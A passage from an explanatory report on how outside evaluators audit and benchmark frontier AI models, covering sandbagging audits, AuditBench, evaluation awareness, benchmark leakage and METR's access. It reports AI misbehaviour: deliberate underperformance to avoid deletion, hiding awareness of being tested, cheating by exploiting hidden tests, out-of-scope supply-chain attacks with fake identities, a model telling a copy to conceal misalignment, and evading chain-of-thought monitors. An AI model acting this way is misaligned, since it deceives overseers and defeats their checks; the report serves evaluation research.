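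An evaluator can therefore use this training to remove sandbagging without being able to prove that the model was sandbagging. That may be enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the main question is what the model can do. The evaluator doesn't strictly need the weights, since a developer's fine-tuning service would work if it accepted the training example and let the evaluator test the result.

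To expose sandbagging, the training has to use the right test. Training Oak on two other kinds of task did not improve its puzzle-solving, which the blue team took as evidence that it was not sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't raise their scores either, so a helpful-only version from the developer would probably not have exposed the sandbagging models. For open-ended research tasks, evaluators may not have a correct answer to train on.

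Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method would succeed, because the two games involved one blue team and ten models. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals.

### AuditBench

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and ran the same audit many times with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on fictional documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which worked better than the other.

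The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up. The table gives some of the results and the access each set-up needs.

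| Set-up | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Endpoint that accepts text without a chat template | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | Control of the chat template | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Endpoint that accepts the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Ordinary chat endpoint | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | As above | 34.5% to 35.0% |
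| Honesty steering | Ability to alter activations | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote a varied set of prompts for the technique, so the agent received many results at once. Without the helper, the agent used the techniques badly or not at all. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

The three best set-ups are all black-box, meaning they don't use the model's internals. But two of them need control over the chat template, which an ordinary chat endpoint doesn't give. An auditor limited to chat would get a result closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

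These techniques seem to work better partly because they draw out traces of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas no white-box tool helped with it.

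White-box tools helped with some of the other models. On models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but on one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. On the same model, activation oracles, which are AI models that describe activations in plain language, raised successes to 14, and text completion with a helper raised them to 15.

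Often a tool found relevant evidence but the agent failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

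Three of the four human teams succeeded in the audit by Marks and colleagues, so AuditBench's poor white-box result may be partly due to the agent's limitations. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. The AuditBench results are good evidence of what Claude Haiku 4.5 could do with each tool, but weaker evidence of what an expert could do with a model's weights.

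### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism. They need such models because they can score an audit only if they already know the flaw, but the training method can determine which tool performs best. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) states in its subtitle that interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology".

*Pando* (2026) tests how much audits depend on a model's own explanations. Its 720 models make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Some explain the rule truthfully, some give no explanation and some give a false one. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method, since an auditor could simply ask the model for its rule. *Pando* also reports that most white-box methods failed despite having access to the model's internals.

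Damage from training may explain some of these failures. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a method that did less harm to their general abilities, then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens, which translates activations from a model's middle layers into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A benchmark built from damaged models could therefore underrate the logit lens.

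Wang and colleagues also built their own models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with biases in medical reasoning. One bias led a model to recommend lower doses for Asian patients, and another led a model to choose more aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI agent audited 163 versions. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Black-box audits did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's race, gender or age (a correlation of 0.79). An endpoint that hides the chain of thought would remove much of that evidence. Bau also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, so these mixed results don't come only from critics of white-box audits.

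Planted flaws can be easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerged gradually might not. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging into the models directly, so the models had no need to reason about it, and auditors who looked for such reasoning would have found none.

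AuditBench's main results and both sandbaggers in the final game are based on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters. Nobody has run a comparable blind audit on a model of that size with a known flaw, so evaluators can't use these success rates to estimate their chances of finding a flaw in K3.

### Models that recognise a test

Since 2024, supporters of white-box access have gained a new argument based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well for evaluators and differently after release, so good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of safety. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a post written with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, makes this argument.

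Apollo Research's best evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested comes from an experiment with OpenAI on the closed model o3. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results suggest that the belief itself affects behaviour. The experiment required editing o3's chain of thought, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

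A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found signs of awareness in the model's output in 0.8% of cases and unspoken signs in its activations in 6.5%. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If this trend continues, evaluators will learn less about evaluation awareness from the chain of thought alone.

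Apollo Research wants, at a minimum, access to a model's raw chain of thought and activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants endpoints that let evaluators suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo tests models for the leading developers before release, so it would benefit from this access itself.

The sandbagging game supports the claim that behaviour can mislead, since Cedar looked like an honest, weaker model throughout the first phase. But Cedar's behaviour depended on a password, and neither the game nor AuditBench was designed around a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. The experiments therefore can't show directly whether white-box access would solve that problem.

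The audits also give reasons to be cautious about the tools. Taylor and colleagues could trace some of the probes' false alarms to double negatives because they knew which models were innocent. Nobody knows how often Mythos Preview really recognised a test, so the 6.5% can't be checked against a correct figure. AuditBench's false confessions show that steering a model towards honesty can produce misbehaviour that is poor evidence about the original model. Suppressing evaluation awareness is a different intervention, but it also alters activations and could have the same problem. An evaluator could check for this by making random changes of the same size to the activations and seeing whether they have the same effect.

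The evidence is better for some of the shallower kinds of access on Apollo Research's list. In a test described by O'Brien, o3 read a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would face deletion. It worked out all the correct answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it. The sandbagging was obvious from the model's reasoning, but the score alone would have looked like a lack of ability. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar when transcripts and prompts had not. An evaluator could both read a model's reasoning and fine-tune it on the developer's servers, without a copy of the weights.

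Apollo Research also proposes that outside evaluators should normally get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators have. The argument for this doesn't depend on interpretability tools being reliable, because if a developer cites a probe or a steering experiment as evidence that its model is safe, outsiders need the same access to check whether the tool gave a false result.

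## ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath: benchmarks limited by the product or API

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a host that receives them could store them and later train a model on them. That model would score higher without being any better at the skill the test measures. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has concentrated on developers' security and often overlooked evaluators' privacy, and that without that privacy, an evaluation's independence and results are hard to trust.

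Suppose a model can fairly answer a share *a* of the questions, a share *f* has leaked at random, and the model gets every leaked question right. Its score is then

*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)

On a 120-question test, a model with a true score of 30% would gain 3.5 points from six leaked questions. The evaluator can prevent this by withholding the questions from the host, but then has no result to publish. If the evaluator sends the questions, it has to rely on the host's promise to delete them.

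### ARC Prize's rules and FrontierMath's exceptions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how well a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, divides the unpublished tasks into a Private set and a Semi-Private set. In ARC-AGI-2, the second benchmark in the series, each set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation uses the Private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, to decide its prize competition. It tests commercial models on the Semi-Private set, which it sends to their providers' APIs.

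ARC Prize's testing policy requires every provider it tests to promise not to keep the data, under a zero data retention agreement. ARC Prize still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also keeps web search off, because a model could leak a task to the web by searching for it.

To look for leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and Semi-Private tasks. When outsiders submit their own ARC-AGI-2 systems, it expects the two scores to be within three points of each other. But if the two sets were equally hard, five leaked tasks could go unnoticed, because they would add only 2.9 points to the score of a model that scores 30%. Chance could hide an even larger leak, since a 30% score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about four points. ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap between the sets as a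 possible sign of exposure. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier, but the public tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so a leak of its Semi-Private set would widen the gap.

For open models, ARC Prize uses another public host only if the developer has no API. Epoch AI instead prefers outside hosts when it tests open models on FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems, according to *How far behind are open models*. FrontierMath has had 338 problems since a revision in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 of them as public. Epoch AI publishes models' full FrontierMath transcripts only for public problems.

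OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has many of the private problems anyway. Before the revision, it had the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 30 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know the details of this arrangement. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

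Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI to check for an unfair advantage. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI has. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting, since a leak should have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI has. However, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference, so the withheld problems may be easier for the model. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a small benefit from having seen the other problems. Testing other developers' models on the same two groups would help to show whether the withheld problems are easier.

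### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026, ARC Prize's rule on data retention kept it from testing Claude Fable 5, one of the leading models. Anthropic required prompts and replies to be kept for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law made it necessary. Anthropic's requirement also applied on other companies' platforms, such as Azure, so an evaluator could not avoid it by changing hosts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that the requirement overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, though Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data.

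ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*. Other evaluators accepted the terms for at least some of their tests. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI published scores, although Fable 5's public service refused some prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Epoch AI also planned to test the model, according to a June note reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

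Anthropic wanted the logs so it could defend against misuse and cyberattacks. The developer's security therefore conflicts with the evaluator's, because the logs that help a developer recognise an attacker also contain the evaluator's questions. A promise not to train on the logs removes the most obvious danger, but the questions still stay on someone else's servers for a month.

After customers complained, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the system as offering the same privacy as zero retention. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Readers therefore could not compare Astra with one of its main rivals on that benchmark.

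### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the Semi-Private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game.

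A game takes many requests to the API, so a model's success depends on what it can retain from earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve the game and lets the model write notes, but the model must choose what to keep in them. A model that leaves out something useful may have to work it out again.

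The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the provider designed for its own model. With Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning state between requests in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from its earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

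| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

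The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so the 1.3-point difference between "high" and "max" in the Provider Adapter may be chance. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more than that at retail prices.

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. ARC Prize did not publish separate scores for the two memory features, but if "none" really turns reasoning off, there would be little reasoning state to preserve, so most of the gain at that level probably came from keeping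 more of the conversation.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons because every company's model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Another advantage is that evaluators can read the notes, where they could see, for example, that Astra had invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves.

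The Provider Adapter is a better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's memory features. It was also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, including public games, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. It is also arguably fairer, since human players don't lose their train of thought between moves. The same interface can also suit one model better than another, for instance if a developer trained its model to rely on a particular kind of memory. These are good reasons to publish the Provider Adapter score, but not to compare it with another model's Standard score.

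Many people made that comparison anyway. They set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that was tested in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Claims about how Astra compares with humans also depend on the harness. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the level. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that this "effectively" amounts to human parity, but the quotation doesn't name the harness. The result shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

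ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human players had no code interpreter.

With a closed model, evaluators cannot examine how OpenAI's memory features work or apply them to a rival's model. OpenAI could also change these features without changing the weights, which might change Astra's score. Evaluators with open weights could write their own memory system and use it with every model in the comparison. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses under separate labels, so readers can choose the score relevant to their question.

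### Entering FrontierMath by hand

Some models are available only in a chat product, so evaluators can't connect their own harness. In 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computing power, in the Gemini app but not through an API. Google commissioned Epoch AI to test the model's math ability, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how four employees entered all 350 FrontierMath problems into the app over several days.

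For each problem, an evaluator pasted the question into a fixed prompt, saved the full reply and copied the answer, a short piece of Python code, into a file. They also took a screenshot to prove that Deep Think was switched on, which a colleague checked. If the app gave no reply, they tried up to ten times, but nine problems never got one. If Epoch AI counted these as wrong, that could have lowered the overall score by at most about 2.6 points.

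The evaluators set the app not to store their conversations or use them for training. But the private problems still reached Google's servers, and the app could search the web, which ARC Prize avoids because of the risk of leaks.

Epoch AI could not test Deep Think in exactly the same way as other models. Epoch AI's usual program lets a model run Python repeatedly and then submit an answer through a separate tool. The current version allows a million tokens per problem and requires an answer after 660,000. In the app, Deep Think used its own code and search tools inside Google's system, and its chain of thought was hidden. Epoch AI judged Deep Think on whether it gave the right answer in the chat, and chose not to imitate the usual program by hand.

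This meant correcting some answers by hand. Deep Think sometimes left out the code, repeated it or used the wrong format, even though its answer was clearly right. Epoch AI accepted nine such answers because it had required the Python format only for its own convenience.

| | Score with corrections | Approximate score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 29% | 26% |
| Tier 4 | 10% | 8% |

Both corrected scores were records at the time. Epoch AI said the method was not "completely comparable" with its usual one and noted that Google had released a variant of the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By Google's own tests, the public variant would have earned a bronze. The FrontierMath scores apply to the version and tools available to Google's customers and would be a poor estimate of the gold-medal variant's ability.

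Manual testing also makes repeated runs laborious. Epoch AI later compared Deep Think's single run with 32 runs of GPT-5. Entering 350 problems by hand 32 times would take 11,200 conversations. Deep Think's single-run score on the non-public Tier 4 problems, five correct out of 48, has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Built-in search can also change a result. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product with web search, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system in the comparison had solved, and Epoch AI thinks search is the likely reason. FrontierMath allows search because its problems are private and finding relevant papers is part of research. Search is a bigger problem when the questions are published. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that an evaluator found Grok 4 Heavy, which also lacked an API, often looking up existing write-ups of the problems.

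GPT-5 Pro allows a rare direct comparison between a chat product and an API. Epoch AI first tested the model by hand in the web app, then with its standard program once OpenAI released the API. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six of 48 problems each time. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in at least one. The matching totals are reassuring, but with so few correct answers, the tests could easily have missed a difference of several points between the app and the API.

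Google first offered Deep Think through an API with an upgrade to its successor, Gemini 3, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

### When the API exists but fails

Testers sometimes have to run a model by hand even when it has an API. In January 2026, Epoch AI's API requests to GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out, so Epoch AI ran the model manually on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%), including four that no model had solved before. The previous record was 19%. Epoch AI described the run as manual in its announcement, and its data table adds "webapp" to the model's version name so that anyone reusing the data can see how the test was done.

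Other evaluators have left out results when a service failed. When Google (2026) compared its new Deep Think with rival models in February 2026, it omitted GPT-5.2's score on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, because requests to OpenAI's API kept timing out. It also excluded Claude Opus 4.6 from two science and mathematics olympiads because the model returned empty replies. Google was comparing its own product with competitors', so readers should not count the missing scores as wins for Deep Think.

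ARC Prize sometimes omits a reasoning level for the same reason, and its policy is to explain each omission. It sees more of these failures at higher reasoning levels. Astra scored best at maximum effort in the Standard harness, so a similar model's missing score could well be its highest.

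## GPT-5.6 Sol: special access on the developer's own servers

Anyone who tests a closed model through its public API also tests the filters the developer has put in front of it. Developers sometimes open a separate endpoint without those filters for chosen evaluators, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. These evaluators can learn more about the model itself, but the developer decides when their access starts and ends, and they may need its approval to publish.

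### Scores "with fallback"

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with extra safeguards around the same underlying model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and kept flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Through the API, the evaluator got a refusal and could mark the question wrong or turn on a "fallback" that sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8.

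Let *r* be the share of questions that the classifiers flag, *a* Fable 5's accuracy on the rest, and *b* Opus 4.8's accuracy on the flagged questions. The two ways of scoring give

refusals marked wrong: (1 − *r*)*a*

with fallback: (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

Neither formula includes Fable 5's accuracy on the flagged questions, because it never saw them.

Vals AI published both scores. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when fallback was allowed, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals were marked wrong. The 37.6-point difference is *rb*, so Opus 4.8 gave about two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. If Opus 4.8 got 90% of the flagged questions right, the classifiers flagged about 42% of the test, and Fable 5 got about 95% of the rest right. The two scores differed by only 0.22 points on Vals AI's overall index, where few questions set off the classifiers.

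Artificial Analysis (2026) published blended scores and recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic had reported fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, since the index contains more hard science questions than most people ask. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Opus 4.8 answered 9% in place of Fable 5, and the blended score was 53%. Fable 5 would therefore have scored at most 62% if it had answered every question itself.

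Artificial Analysis reported that fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens for the later Fable 5.1. That doesn't mean the classifiers had become half as strict, because a short science answer uses far fewer tokens than a long agent task. Flagged requests could also now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic can therefore change a blended score by adjusting the classifiers or replacing the fallback model, without changing Fable itself.

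Results from long agent tasks are harder to attribute to one model, because the model can change partway through. In tests on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, recorded each switch in a separate log but not in the answers. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, but some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves, since only tasks that triggered the classifiers were interrupted.

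A blended score is useful to customers, who will get the same mixture of models and refusals, but it is a poor measure of what someone could do with the model after getting past the classifiers.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

For that second purpose, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers switched off. The test used a simulation to check whether the model would attack software outside the permitted scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people depend on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

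If the classifiers had been on, AISI could not have told whether a run had no attack because the model didn't attempt one or because the filter stopped it. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block attacks like these. The 29.2% figure is therefore more relevant to people who run the model without classifiers, including OpenAI's own staff, or who find a way around them. It is not an estimate of how often customers would see an attack.

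The test may also have affected the rate. Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. Some of its attacks might not have happened if the reply had been "no". However, Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment.

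UK AISI's next major cyber result also came from models without the public safeguards. In December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards. OpenAI's reply is relevant to the risk from ordinary customers, but it doesn't contradict AISI's finding about what the model can do.

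### What OpenAI gave METR

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received more than a single special endpoint from OpenAI. The left column below lists what it received, and the right column gives the likely use of each item.

| What OpenAI supplied | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The final version of the model, through an API | Get results that apply to the released model |
| A "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards | Run tasks that the safeguards might block |
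| The raw chain of thought | Look for deliberate cheating, sandbagging and awareness of the test |
| A set-up guide for Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents | Run the model in the harness that OpenAI built for it |
| Updated answers to a questionnaire about risk | Learn facts about the developer that no endpoint reveals |
| Reports of incidents inside OpenAI, and other benchmark scores | Compare the test results with the model's behaviour elsewhere |

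METR didn't say how long the test took. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

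Deeper access can give a developer more control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample contract terms that keep a version's outputs confidential if that version is still unreleased at the time of publication. An evaluator who tests the released version can publish those results more freely once the model is public. Results from a version without safeguards would still need OpenAI's written approval, because OpenAI never releases that version. OpenAI may therefore have the most power to withhold the results most relevant to dangerous capabilities.

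OpenAI also offers to pay its outside assessors, but the payment never depends on their results. METR declines payment for this work but accepts free access and tokens from developers.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR mainly measures a model's 50% time horizon. It gives the model software tasks for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would take, then finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The fitted curve has the form

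P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks in human working time, and the model itself may finish much faster or slower.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model that METR tested in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 160 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.83. On that curve, the model would have about a 29% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

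METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Sol included exploits in some intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
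|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a drawback. Counting a stolen answer as a failure may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because the model might have been able to do the task without stealing the answer. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would show where Sol's success rate falls to 50%. That is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or about 5.7 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Even 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

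The scoring method used to matter much less. METR found 14 cheating attempts in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes would have raised the horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives METR's estimates as about 6 hours without the cheating and 13 with it. The higher figure was 1.4 times the lower one for Codex-Max, about twice for GPT-5.4, and at least 24 times for Sol. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

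METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion relies partly on the developer's own evidence, because METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. A less restricted endpoint would not have fixed the measurement. METR would have needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, and perhaps different instructions, since it thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

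### What the reasoning and the incidents could show

The raw chain of thought can change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. The scores alone suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, the reasoning showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.

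The evaluator also needs enough reasoning transcripts to support a conclusion. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. It ran 51 of them through an automated monitor, which had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. At that detection rate, finding nothing in 51 transcripts is compatible with sandbagging in up to about 7% of similar runs. METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample.

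METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring might also catch something worse. The detections are reasonable evidence that monitoring would catch clumsy misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that it would catch a model that hides its behaviour well.

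METR acknowledges this and says it could become more worried if future models misbehave less visibly. Suppose a model causes *n* incidents and the developer's monitors catch a share *d* of them. An outsider hears about *nd* incidents at most. If that number falls from 20 to 5, the model may be misbehaving a quarter as often, or the monitors may be catching a quarter of the share they caught before. To tell which, an evaluator has to estimate *d*, for example by planting known incidents and counting how many the monitors find. METR says checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

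In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when told to. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, while UK AISI found the opposite for supply-chain attacks. The two results come from different tests and could both be right, since a model can commit fewer violations overall but more of one serious kind.

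### From o3 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR had much less access when it tested o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's complaint that it had a short time and used "simple agent scaffolds", which are basic software for running a model as an agent. METR expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would have produced higher scores. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave METR statements about matters METR could not test, such as the model's training. By June 2026, METR also had the version without safeguards and the incident reports.

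METR's list of evaluations describes its work on Claude Opus 5.5, published in a report dated 22 September 2026, as a partnership with Anthropic. The list uses the same word for GPT-5.6 Sol and for GPT-4.5, when METR had an early version for seven days. The word shows that the developer cooperated, but readers can't use it to compare how much access METR had.

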